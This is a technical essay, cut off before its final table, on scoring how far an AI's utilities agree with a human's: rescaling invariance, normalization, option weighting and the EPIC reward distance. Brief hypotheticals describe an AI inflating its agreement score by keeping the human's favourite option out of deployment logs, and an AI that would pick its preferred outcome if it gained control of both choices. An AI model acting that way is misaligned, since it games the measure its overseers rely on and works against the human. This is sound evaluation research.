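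One human and one AI can therefore have an agreement score without any interpersonal comparison. Their preferences don't determine who gains more from an option, so a score that depends only on those preferences cannot rely on a claim about who gains more.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, would object to the word "any". Rescaling each party's utilities independently preserves the ratios between that party's utility gaps, so we can still compare one party's ratios with another's. In the running example, option c sits 60% of the way from worst to best for the AI and 20% of the way for the human, whatever the units. Baccelli counts this as a comparison between parties, though not one of levels or gains. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since a claim about who gains more would still need the assumption that the two ranges matter equally.

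### Formulas that fail

The human's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the AI's are 4, 10, 6 and 0.

The option with the highest total still depends on the units. Option b wins with 16 on the original numbers, but a wins once the human's multiplier passes 1.5. Option c never wins, since both parties prefer b. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this. It treats all the utility functions that represent the same preferences as a single point, and shows that the "sum" of two such points is a set containing every preference that respects what the two parties agree on. Picking one member of the set means picking a weight for each party.

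*Euclidean distance* is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. Multiplying the AI's numbers by 10 raises it from 8.2 to 114.5, and adding a constant to one list also changes it. The formula can also rank AIs wrongly. An AI with exactly the human's preferences, but with utilities of 100, 60, 20 and 0, is at a distance of 106.5 from the human, so it looks far less aligned than the AI that disagrees about the best option.

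*Covariance* multiplies the two parties' deviations from their own averages for each option, then averages the products. Adding a constant to all of one party's numbers moves that party's average by the same amount, so the covariance doesn't change. But multiplying the AI's numbers by 10 raises it from 5.5 to 55. Rescaling the two parties' numbers independently can change the covariance's size but not its sign.

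*Uncentred cosine similarity*, a common way to compare lists of numbers in machine learning, has the opposite weakness. It multiplies the two raw utilities for each option, adds the products and divides by the vector lengths of both lists. Multiplying one list by 10 has no effect, because the sum and that list's length both grow tenfold. But subtracting 10 from the AI's numbers takes the similarity from 0.77 to −0.47. An analyst would now report strong disagreement, although the subtraction only moved the AI's zero from its worst option to its best one.

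### Measures for the players of a game

Some researchers have looked for an alignment score in game theory, where each outcome depends on what several players do. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a write-up of research that the alignment researcher Alex Turner mentored, considers three measures. Common-payoff games, where all players get the same payoff, are at one extreme of alignment, and constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are at the other.

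Total utility and covariance are two of the measures, and they fail here for the reasons just given. The write-up's own proposal compares the best total that the players can reach together with what they would have if each could get their favourite outcome at once:

alignment = (highest total utility of any outcome) − (sum of each player's own highest utility).

If we treat the four options as outcomes, this *maximum-welfare measure* is 16 − 20 = −4, where zero is the best possible value. Adding constants has no effect, because both terms shift equally. But multiplying the human's numbers by ten lowers the measure to −6, and dividing them by ten raises it to −0.4, which looks like near-perfect alignment.

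Rescaling does not change whether the measure equals zero. It is zero exactly when some single outcome is best for every player, which depends only on their preferences. A value below zero shows that there is no such outcome, but its size has no meaning without a unit. Even a shared unit would not fix the size. Under the shared-unit assumption in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the option with the highest total is the same on every permitted scale, but multiplying both lists by 10 still turns −4 into −40.

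The extreme cases have a similar problem. In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 whenever the other loses 1, so the payoffs always sum to zero and the measure is −2. Halving one player's payoffs leaves the players' preferences unchanged and still exactly opposed, but the game is no longer constant-sum and the measure becomes −1. The write-up also reports −2 for its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and attributes the match to arbitrary payoff sizes.

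Such measures can pass a list of requirements that includes "consistency with affine transformations" because of how that requirement is applied. The stated reason for it is that affine transformations preserve preferences, which sounds like a requirement that measures survive independent rescaling. But *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* credits total utility with meeting a stronger version because summation is itself an affine transformation. That version requires the measure to be an affine function of the players' utilities, so its value changes with them, whereas a measure that survives independent rescaling must keep the same value.

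A score that is an affine function of the two lists of utilities and survives rescaling is useless. Such a function has the form *k* + *A*(*u*) + *B*(*v*), where *k* is a constant and *A* and *B* are weighted sums of the utilities. Doubling all the human's utilities doubles *A*(*u*), so the score stays the same only if *A*(*u*) is zero for every *u*. The same argument applies to *B*, so every pair of parties gets the score *k*.

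The write-up also considers consistency when each player's utilities change separately. This would be the same as independent rescaling if "consistent" meant "unchanged" and the multipliers had to be positive. But the write-up calls the maximum-welfare measure consistent because it is made of affine pieces, even though its value changes with the units. It also does not exclude negative multipliers. Multiplying one player's utilities by −1 turns a common-payoff game into a constant-sum game, so a score that no affine transformation could change would be the same for these two extremes.

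*α-Rank-Collections* (2022) reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the stricter demand in 1988, when they argued that any solution concept (a rule that picks out how a game should or will be played) should be invariant to positive affine transformations of the players' utilities.

We could ask for too much invariance. The 2021 write-up aims to preserve "the structure of the game", while *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (2021) studies changes that preserve a different kind of structure, which is how each player should respond to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma just mentioned, defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 2. If each player also gets a bonus of 2 whenever the *other* one defects, both should still defect, because neither controls their own bonus. But mutual defection, which each player used to rank third out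 of four outcomes, is now as good as any outcome for both, and the maximum-welfare measure rises from −2 to 0. The bonus has changed what the players want to happen, so an alignment score should change too.

### Formulas that pass

*Pearson correlation* divides the covariance by both parties' standard deviations, which measure how widely each party's utilities are spread. If the AI's utilities change from *v* to *γv* + *δ*, the constant *δ* drops out, as it does for covariance. The factor *γ* multiplies both the covariance and the AI's standard deviation, so it cancels. In the example, the deviations from the average are 5.5, 1.5, −2.5 and −4.5 for the human and −1, 5, 1 and −5 for the AI. Their products add up to 22, and their squares add up to 59 for the human and 52 for the AI, so the correlation is 22/√(59 × 52) = 0.40 on every scale.

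Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, build the property in from the start. They study people who each delegate to an AI agent, and require that a measure of alignment between one person and their agent stay the same under any change that preserves both parties' preferences. They first put each party's utilities in a standard form, by subtracting a typical value *c* and dividing by a measure of size *m*. They prove that two utility functions have the same standard form if and only if they represent the same preferences. The *individual alignment* score is then

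1 − ½ × (size of the difference between the two standard forms),

which is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones. In their experiments, *c* is the average utility and *m* is the Euclidean length of the list. With those choices, two standard forms with correlation *r* are √(2 − 2*r*) apart, so the score equals 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2). For the human and the AI in the example it is 0.45.

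A formula's score can stay the same under every rescaling and still be easy to misread. On individual alignment, two parties whose preferences have zero correlation score 0.29. An AI that is indifferent between all the options scores 0.5, because its standard form is a list of zeros. The indifferent AI therefore scores higher than the AI in the example, even though the example AI's preferences correlate positively with the human's.

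For groups, Sourbut and colleagues use a second score, *collective alignment*. It measures how far each party is from the group's combined utilities and gives more weight to parties with larger numbers. For the human and the AI, the score is 0.45, but it rises to 0.81 when the AI's numbers are multiplied by ten. The combined utilities are then almost entirely the AI's, and the human's disagreement with them gets little weight. As the AI's multiplier grows, the score approaches 1. Sourbut and colleagues require the collective score to stay the same only under changes that preserve the group's ranking by average utility. They note that this generally fixes the relative size of the parties' utilities, so the collective score, unlike their individual score, needs a common unit.

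The simplest formula that passes is the share of pairs that both parties rank the same way. Here it is 4 of 6, as before. *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, is 0.33.

In the table, "multiplying" means multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, and "adding" means adding a constant to them.

| Formula | Original value | After one rescaling | What breaks it |
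|---|---|---|---|
| Option with the highest total | b | a (human × 10) | Multiplying |
| Euclidean distance | 8.2 | 114.5 (AI × 10) | Multiplying or adding |
| Covariance | 5.5 | 55 (AI × 10) | Multiplying |
| Uncentred cosine similarity | 0.77 | −0.47 (AI − 10) | Adding |
| Maximum-welfare measure | −4 | −6 (human × 10) | Multiplying |
| Collective alignment | 0.45 | 0.81 (AI × 10) | Multiplying |
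| Individual alignment | 0.45 | 0.45 | Nothing |
| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 | Nothing |
| Pairs ranked alike | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Nothing |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.33 | Nothing |

### Why a single pair gives only a ranking

An agreement formula that survives independent rescaling cannot score one pair of options at a time and still count strong preferences for more than weak ones, because rescaling can turn any two utility values into any other two in the same order.

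Say that a party's utilities are *u*(x) and *u*(y), with *u*(x) the larger, and that we would like them to be *p* and *q* instead, with *p* larger than *q*. Set

*α* = (*p* − *q*) / (*u*(x) − *u*(y)) and *β* = *p* − *αu*(x).

Both differences are positive, so *α* is positive and the change is a legitimate rescaling. It takes *u*(x) to *p*, by the choice of *β*, and *u*(y) to *p* − *α*(*u*(x) − *u*(y)) = *p* − (*p* − *q*) = *q*. For instance, the human's 10 and 6 for a and b become 10 and 0 if we multiply by 2.5 and subtract 15. A different rescaling would make them 1,000 and 999.

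So if a formula scores each pair of options using only the two parties' utilities for those options, and the score doesn't change when each party's utilities are rescaled independently, it can reflect only which option each party prefers, or that a party is indifferent. Baccelli explains this by counting degrees of freedom. A utility scale has two, its zero and its unit, and choosing values for two options fixes both. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen used the same fact to extend Arrow's impossibility theorem from rankings to utilities built from lotteries.

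Covariance and Kendall's tau show the difference between keeping the gaps and keeping only the order. For each pair of options, multiply the human's gap by the AI's:

| Pair | Human's gap | AI's gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | −6 | −24 |
| a, c | 8 | −2 | −16 |
| a, d | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| b, c | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| b, d | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| c, d | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The products add up to 88, and dividing by 16, the square of the number of options, gives the covariance of 5.5. Kendall's tau uses only the signs of the products, four positive and two negative. Pearson correlation also uses the sizes of the gaps, and it survives rescaling only because it divides them by a spread calculated from all four options. It therefore depends on which other options are in the set, even when the question is how far the parties agree about a and b.

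### What ranking scores leave out

Ranking scores stay the same under any change that keeps each party's order of preference, not just positive affine changes. An analyst can therefore use them when only the order is known, as when a party's choices are too consistent to reveal the size of its utility gaps. However, they don't distinguish between parties that have the same order but very different attitudes to risk.

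Consider two AIs, P and Q, that both rank the options b, c, a, d.

| Option | Human | AI P | AI Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| b | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| c | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q each agree with the human on 4 of 6 pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.33 for both. But P's utility for a, the human's favourite option, is close to its utility for its own favourite, and its strongest preference is to avoid d. Q's utility for a is almost as low as for d. P's utilities have a correlation of 0.60 with the human's, and Q's have a correlation of −0.03. Suppose each AI must choose between a for certain and an even chance of b or d. The human would take a, which has a utility of 10 against an expected 3 for the gamble. P would also take a, with 8 against 5. Q would take the gamble, with an expected 5 against 1 for a, and this would give the human a 50% chance of their worst option, a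 risk that no score based on rankings can reveal.

Ranking scores don't always agree with each other either. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) gives an example with three ways to spend an evening. From worst to best, Xaviera ranks them basketball, movie, blues pub. Yvette ranks them movie, pub, basketball, and Zelda reverses Xaviera's ranking. Yvette disagrees with Xaviera about two of the three pairs, while Zelda disagrees with Xaviera about all three, so Yvette seems closer to Xaviera. But Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each option moves and halves the total, puts both at a distance of 2 from Xaviera. Ha and Haddawy point out that measures of this kind number the places 1, 2, 3 and so on, although any increasing sequence would represent the ranking equally well.

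One formula counts disagreements over lotteries by taking the probability that the parties rank two randomly drawn lotteries differently. This score depends only on preferences over lotteries, so it doesn't change when each party's utilities are rescaled independently, and the utilities don't have to be put in a standard form first. It also captures differences in strength of preference that rankings of the options miss. For example, two parties might rank three options the same way, but one cares almost only about getting the best option and the other almost only about avoiding the worst. Between two random lotteries, one option's probability changes in one direction and the other two change in the opposite direction. The parties disagree when the middle option is the odd one out, because the chances of the best and the worst then rise or fall together. Each option is equally likely to be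 the odd one out, so the parties disagree about nearly a third of all pairs of lotteries despite their identical rankings. That figure assumes that every lottery is equally likely to be drawn, including many that neither party would ever face.

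## Choosing the options, their weights and the normalization

Many scores stay the same when the AI's and people's utilities are rescaled independently, but these scores don't all give the same result. Almost all of them also depend on which options someone chooses to list.

### The same preferences with different scores

The choice of options can change the measured correlation even when neither party's utilities change. Over the options a, b, c and d, the human's utilities are 10, 6, 2 and 0, the AI's are 4, 10, 6 and 0, and their Pearson correlation is 0.40. If the analyst drops d, the option both parties like least, the deviations from the new averages are 4, 0 and −4 for the human and −2.67, 3.33 and −0.67 for the AI. Their products add up to −8, so the correlation is −8/√(32 × 18.67) = −0.33. If the analyst instead lists d three times, perhaps because three colleagues each suggested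 a different wording of it, the correlation is 52/√(86 × 85.33) = 0.61.

Ranking scores have the same problem. Without d, the parties agree on one of the three pairs, and Kendall's tau falls from 0.33 to −0.33. With three copies of d, they agree on 10 of the 12 pairs of different options, and tau is 0.67.

Listing d three times gives it three times the weight of any other option. An analyst who can choose the weights freely can get any correlation from −1 to 1. The correlation is −1 if only a and b have weight, because the parties rank those two in opposite orders, and 1 if only b and d have weight. Moving the weight gradually from a to d changes the correlation continuously, so it passes through every value in between. The same argument works for any two parties who agree about one pair of options and disagree about another. Identical preferences have a correlation of 1 and exactly opposite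 preferences a correlation of −1 whatever the weights, but for all other preferences the correlation depends on the list.

### Picking one utility function for each party

Of the many utility functions that represent a party's preferences, *normalization* picks one by a fixed rule, which the analyst applies to both parties. *Range normalization* gives the worst option 0 and the best option 1:

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*).

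*Variance normalization* gives the utilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If each option *x* has a weight *w*(*x*) and the weights add up to 1, the formulas are

*μ* = Σ *w*(*x*) *u*(*x*),

*σ*² = Σ *w*(*x*) (*u*(*x*) − *μ*)²,

normalized utility of *x* = (*u*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*.

Both formulas give the same numbers after any positive affine rescaling of *u*. With equal weights, the example becomes:

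| Option | Human, range | AI, range | Human, variance | AI, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.4 | 1.43 | −0.28 |
| b | 0.6 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.65 | 0.28 |
| d | 0 | 0 | −1.17 | −1.39 |

The human and the AI have the same utility for d under range normalization, but the AI's is lower under variance normalization. We can't tell from either result who would mind d more. Some philosophers defend one rule or the other as a way to treat people equally when adding up their utilities, but an analyst who only wants an agreement score doesn't need to take a side. Pearson correlation is the weighted average of the products of the two variance-normalized utilities.

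The individual alignment score of Sourbut and colleagues covers both rules, because it allows different choices of the number *c* subtracted from a party's utilities and the measure of size *m* they are then divided by. If the utilities are rescaled or shifted by a constant, *c* has to change in the same way, as the mean, the median and the midpoint between best and worst all do. The size *m* has to be a norm, a measure of length that doubles when every number in the list doubles, and the same norm has to measure the distance between the two normalized lists.

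If *c* is the mean and *m* is the Euclidean norm, each normalized list has length 1 and the products of the two lists' matching entries add up to their correlation *r*, so the score is 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2). The score depends only on *r*, which changes with the options listed. Removing d lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.19, and listing d three times raises it to 0.56.

Sourbut and colleagues show that normalizing utilities by one norm and measuring distance by another can make an AI look more misaligned than one whose preferences are exactly opposite to the human's. Suppose everyone's utilities are scaled to run from −1 to 1 and distances are Euclidean. If a human's utilities for three options are −1, 0 and 1, an AI with exactly opposite preferences has 1, 0 and −1, at a distance of 2.83. An AI with 1, 1 and −1 is at a distance of 3, even though it is indifferent between the first two options,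 which the exact opposite ranks in the reverse of the human's order.

There is more than one consistent choice, however. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* pairs the Euclidean norm with variance normalization, the sum of absolute differences with equalizing the average distance from the median, and the largest single difference with range normalization. The paper argues for the Euclidean norm partly because it treats all directions in the space of utilities alike, but acknowledges that this norm is "not obviously correct".

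### What a correlation means in terms of choices

A correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be turned into a rate of disagreement about lotteries.

The difference between two lotteries over a, b, c and d is a list of changes in probability that add up to zero, such as 10 percentage points less for a and 10 more for b. A party prefers the second lottery if the total is positive when each change is multiplied by the party's utility for that option and the results are added up. Doubling all the changes doubles the total without changing its sign, so only the direction of the difference matters.

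Now suppose that someone draws this direction at random, with every direction equally likely. Picture each party's utilities, after subtracting the average, as an arrow. The correlation is the cosine of the angle *θ* between the human's arrow and the AI's. Each party likes the directions on its own arrow's side of a dividing line at right angles to the arrow. In the plane that contains both arrows, the two dividing lines also cross at the angle *θ*. The parties disagree about the directions that fall in the two wedges between the lines, each of which takes up *θ* out of the full circle of 2*π*. The probability of disagreement is therefore 2*θ*/2*π*, or

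arccos(*r*)/*π*.

For the human and the AI, *θ* is about 67 degrees out of a possible 180, so they disagree about 37% of the time. Two parties with a correlation of zero disagree half the time. The two parties mentioned earlier ranked three options alike, but one cared almost only about the best and the other almost only about the worst. Their correlation is close to 0.5, which again gives nearly a third.

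The figure of 37% depends on the assumption that lotteries are drawn uniformly. If every available lottery gave d the same probability, only the chances of a, b and c could differ, and the parties would disagree 61% of the time. If they compared only sure options, with every pair equally likely, they would disagree 33% of the time. The parties' preferences don't determine which of these ways of drawing lotteries is right.

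Unequal weights can be interpreted similarly. Suppose that options turn up in deployment with frequencies equal to the weights, and that we compare two long logs with the same number of cases. By chance, each option will appear a little more often in one log than in the other. Each log defines a lottery in which an option's probability is its share of the cases. The differences between the logs in average human utility and average AI utility then follow bell curves whose correlation is *r*, the weighted correlation of the utilities. The human and the AI therefore disagree about which log is better with probability arccos(*r*)/*π* again. This interpretation makes the weights easier to think about, but the prediction only covers lotteries that differ by ordinary chance variation. It could be far off for a change to the system that made option d much more common and left everything else alone.

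### Equal weight for every option on the list

The easiest policy is to list the options and give each the same weight. Mazeika and colleagues did this when they compared language models. They fitted each model's utilities for 500 outcomes, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of models, and found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence.

They curated the 500 outcomes themselves. Of the 20 examples they print, seven are things the model receives, including a kayak, a horse and $10, and one is a devastating asteroid impact. If every outcome counts equally, gifts carry about a third of the weight in those examples and global catastrophe a twentieth. Had they added 50 disasters that every model ranks near the bottom, the similarities would probably all have been higher, just as the correlation rises here when d appears three times. The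 trend towards convergence might well hold with a different list. But a similarity of 0.8 between two models describes their utilities over that list, so it isn't comparable with a figure from another list.

Near-duplicates are a practical problem because people and language models write many versions of the same thing. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study this problem for reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. They prove that, under the standard fitting method, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the learned rewards. The method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers are included.

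They also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard method gave the highest average reward to romance. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, it gave the highest average reward to art.

Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving similar options smaller weights. They represent each option as a point in a space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other option. In their illustration, the options are three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth option is added very close to one of the corners weighted 0.375, that corner's weight falls to 0.025 and the new option gets 0.395, for a combined weight of 0.42. The other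 two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that fitting with these weights is robust to near-copies, and in the Paris experiment the average rewards barely moved.

The same weights would help with an agreement score. Three exact copies of d would split d's share of the space between them, and the correlation would be the same as with one copy. But someone has to choose the space and the distance. Procaccia and colleagues used a language model to summarize each text numerically, and took a cube as the space of all possible answers. They found similar results with other choices of the space, and note that other weighting schemes could also work. Their proof assumes that nobody's rewards differ much between nearby points. This assumption seems safe for two descriptions of Paris that differ by an adjective, but much less safe for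 two instructions that differ by the word "not". The weights also can't make up for a missing option. If d isn't on the list, its part of the space goes to the nearest options and is counted using the parties' utilities for those options.

Duplicates can also come from describing a situation in too much detail. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a write-up of research on combining utility functions, raises this as an objection to variance normalization. One of its examples is the colour of the ink in a proposal. The effect on a correlation can be large. Suppose an AI will face one of two equally likely situations, each with two possible actions. The human and the AI want opposite actions in the first situation and the same action in the second, and the stakes are equal throughout. There are four possible plans for which action to take in each situation, and the correlation between the human's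 and the AI's expected utilities over these plans is 0.

Now suppose that the second situation is equally likely to involve a document in blue or black ink, and that the AI sees the colour before it acts. Neither party cares about the colour, but a plan now has to specify an action for each one. This makes eight plans, and the correlation over them is −0.33. Half of these plans do the right thing for one colour and the wrong thing for the other, so the plans' results vary less in the situation where the parties agree. Their disagreement in the other situation therefore has more effect on the score.

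### Weights from deployment

Weighting options by how often they occur in use avoids arbitrary lists and makes the score reflect the outcomes users actually get. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, requires researchers who measure the correlation between simulated agents' objectives to declare the distribution from which they sample the simulation's states. Farzulla warns that agents with supposedly opposed targets may not have negatively correlated objectives in the states they can reach.

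But an AI's own choices partly determine what occurs in deployment. In the running example, the human's favourite option is a, while the AI prefers b and c to a. If the AI always avoids a, a never appears in the logs. The correlation over b, c and d alone, with equal weights, is 0.95, so the AI gets a very high score by never letting the human have their favourite option. An analyst could reduce this effect by taking frequencies from before the AI was in use, or from cases in which people made the decision.

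Frequencies also change over time. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* deals with a version of this problem, because its preferred methods need weights over all the options that a decision-maker might face. It proposes using the probabilities that the decision-maker would give those options before having any evidence, because current probabilities change with every decision and every piece of news, and the normalization would change with them. The starting probabilities stay fixed, but they can't be read from a log and may differ between people.

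The same article discusses whether to normalize within each decision or across all of them. Normalizing within each decision is much easier, but it treats every decision as equally important to every party. Whether to tell a lie may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian, and normalizing within that decision would hide the difference. Averaging the correlations calculated for each decision causes the same problem in agreement scores, because a disagreement about the font of a report then counts as much as one about deleting a database.

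### Only the outcomes that rational players would reach

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has objected that a correlation over all the outcomes of a game weights them equally, including those that no sensible player would bring about, and that these can determine the result. The following game is an extreme example. The human picks a row and the AI picks a column, and each cell gives the human's utility followed by the AI's.

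| | AI picks left | AI picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Human picks bottom | −10, 10 | 1, 1 |

The top row is better for the human whatever the AI does. An AI that expects the human to pick the top row will pick the right-hand column, and both get 2. Yet the correlation over the four cells is −0.98, close to the −1 for exactly opposite preferences. The bottom-left cell causes this, since the correlation over the other three is 1.

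Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight. They considered taking the weights from a game's equilibria, the outcomes at which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. They rejected this because which outcomes are equilibria depends on how capable the players are, and they want to measure preferences separately from capabilities. They argue that how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree.

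In this game, the human can avoid the bottom-left cell only because they control the row. The AI likes that cell best and would choose it if it ever gained control of both choices. Weights that leave the cell out would give this AI a perfect score until it became more powerful. That seems a good reason to keep the cell in if we are worried about AI systems gaining new abilities.

If all the weight goes to the one outcome that the players reach, nothing varies and the correlation is undefined (0/0). Many games have several equilibria, and Sourbut and colleagues point out that even after an analyst has decided which outcomes are plausible, they must still choose how to weight them.

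Turner's underlying complaint is that correlation does not depend on how rational the players are, whereas alignment seems to depend on what actually happens as well as on incentives. Sourbut and colleagues see this independence as an advantage. An operator who wants to know how a particular human and AI will fare in this game next week has reason to follow Turner and give more weight to the outcomes they are likely to reach. But the result would be a forecast for that pair in their present circumstances, and it could change even if what they want stayed the same.

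### Scores that need no weights

Range normalization uses only the best and worst options, so it needs no weights. That isn't enough to make a score free of them, because averaging the differences between two range-normalized lists brings the weights back in. The average difference in the example is 0.35 with one copy of d and 0.23 with three. To avoid weights altogether, the analyst also has to take the largest difference. This is the version of individual alignment that Sourbut and colleagues use in a worked example about two self-driving cars choosing routes. On the scale from 0 to 1, it comes to

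1 − (largest difference between the two parties' range-normalized utilities).

In the running example, the largest difference is 0.6, at option a, so the score is 0.40. It matches the correlation only by coincidence, as changing the list of options shows. The last row of the table adds a catastrophe that both parties give a utility of −90.

| Change to the list | Range-based score | Pearson correlation |
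|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| d appears three times | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| c dropped | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| d dropped | 0 | −0.33 |
| Catastrophe added | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The range-based score doesn't change if we add copies of d or drop c, which is neither party's best or worst option. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five normalizations and finds that only range normalization is unaffected by copies. Range normalization also passes the test with the coloured ink.

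However, dropping d lowers the score from 0.40 to 0, the lowest possible value. Without d, the human's best option is the AI's worst, and such an option always makes the largest difference 1. Sourbut and colleagues warn that this version can give a score of 0 to parties whose preferences are not opposite, as it does here, where the human and the AI still agree that b is better than c.

Adding the catastrophe has the reverse effect. Both parties want to avoid it so much more than anything else that their disagreements about a, b and c shrink to at most 6% of the range, and the score rises to 0.94. Correlation has the same problem when all the options have equal weight. But an analyst using correlation can give the catastrophe less weight, and at a weight of one part in ten thousand the correlation is 0.43. With the range-based score, the analyst can only count a catastrophe fully or leave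 it out, however unlikely it is.

A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly objects that range normalization lets wildly hypothetical outcomes determine behaviour. The reply is that the extremes are the best and worst expected results that an agent's own policies could achieve, which are less outlandish than the best and worst imaginable. For an AI, though, those extremes depend on what it can do, so the score would again mix preference with ability. According to another comment, variance is easier than range to estimate by sampling. A few hundred randomly chosen options usually give a fair estimate of the spread of a party's utilities, but they will probably miss the very best and worst options, on which the range-based score depends.

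## Comparing reward functions for agents that act over time

An AI that acts over time passes through a long series of states, and there are too many possible paths to list each one as an option. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, describe goals step by step instead. A *reward function* R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to each *transition*, in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and reaches state *s*′. The utility of a path is its total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy produces a lottery over paths, and the agent prefers policies with higher expected utility.

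### Rewards that cancel along a path

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves these preferences unchanged, as it does for any utility function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that rewards have a second kind of freedom. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and add

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for every transition. This is *potential shaping*, and it never changes which policies are best. Engineers use it to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal.

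Suppose a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, and at each step it either stays or switches rooms. The discount factor is 0.5. The human wants the robot in the kitchen and gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. The AI's reward function adds shaping to the human's, using a potential of 0 for the hall and −4 for the kitchen.

| Step | Human's reward | Shaping | AI's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
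| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | +2 | 3 |

The AI and the human prefer the same paths, even though their two columns of rewards have a correlation of −0.24 and the AI seems to dislike entering the kitchen and to love leaving it. The shaping subtracts 2 from the AI's reward when it enters the kitchen and adds 4 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, these cancel, because discounting makes the 4 worth exactly 2. If it stays, the shaping adds 4 and subtracts 2 again. Starting from the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 2 to both parties, and staying in the hall is worth 0 to both. Starting from the kitchen, every path is worth 4 more to the AI than to the human, so the AI still prefers to stay.

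The same thing happens with any potential. Along a path, shaping adds each later state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, with matching discounts, so only −Φ of the first state remains. For a given starting state, shaping therefore adds the same constant to the utility of every path, like the shift in an ordinary positive affine rescaling. Shaping allows more freedom than that shift because the constant can be spread over single steps and can differ between starting states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that shaping preserves the whole ranking of lotteries over endless paths if and only if those lotteries have the same distribution of starting states.

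Because of this, we can't measure agreement by correlating the two parties' total rewards over whole paths. Suppose the robot starts in either room and either stays there or switches rooms once, which gives four paths. The correlation over these paths is 0.45, even though the human and the AI agree completely about what the robot should do. The correlation gets closer to zero as the difference between the two rooms' potentials grows.

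### EPIC removes the shaping and then correlates

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that is unaffected by shaping or scale.

The first step replaces each reward function with a standard version, in which any shaping has cancelled out. Let *m*(*s*) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the destination are drawn at random, and let *M* be the average of *m* over all states. The standard version is

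*C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γm*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*) − *γM*.

Raising the potential of *s* lowers the reward for leaving *s* and the average *m*(*s*) by the same amount, so subtracting *m*(*s*) from the reward cancels the change. Adding *γm*(*s*′) likewise cancels a change in the potential of the destination, *s*′. In the example, the AI's averages are −0.5 for the hall and 3.5 for the kitchen, and *M* is 1.5. The step from hall to kitchen becomes −1 + 1.75 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.5. For both the AI and the human, every step into the kitchen becomes 0.5 and every step into the hall becomes −0.5.

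The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two standard versions, √((1 − *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is their correlation. The distance is 0 for the human and the AI here, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards. Multiplying either party's rewards by a positive number does not change it. It equals one minus the individual alignment score of Sourbut and colleagues, applied to steps instead of outcomes. If both parties' rewards depend only on the state reached, there is no shaping to remove and EPIC reduces to a plain correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut.

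The analyst has to choose how to draw the states and actions for the averages, and also needs a *coverage distribution*, which says how much each transition counts in the correlation. As with any correlation, these weights affect the result. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and they prove a bound that shows why. Suppose that the policies that are best for the human and for the AI never reach any transition with more than *K* times its probability under the coverage distribution. The human's loss from the AI's best policy is then at most

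16*K* × (size of the human's rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − *γ*),

where the size is the Euclidean norm. If the coverage distribution leaves out transitions that the AI will make, no finite *K* works and the bound disappears.

Their main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and then trained new policies on each learned function. The table gives the distances under three coverage distributions, taken from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

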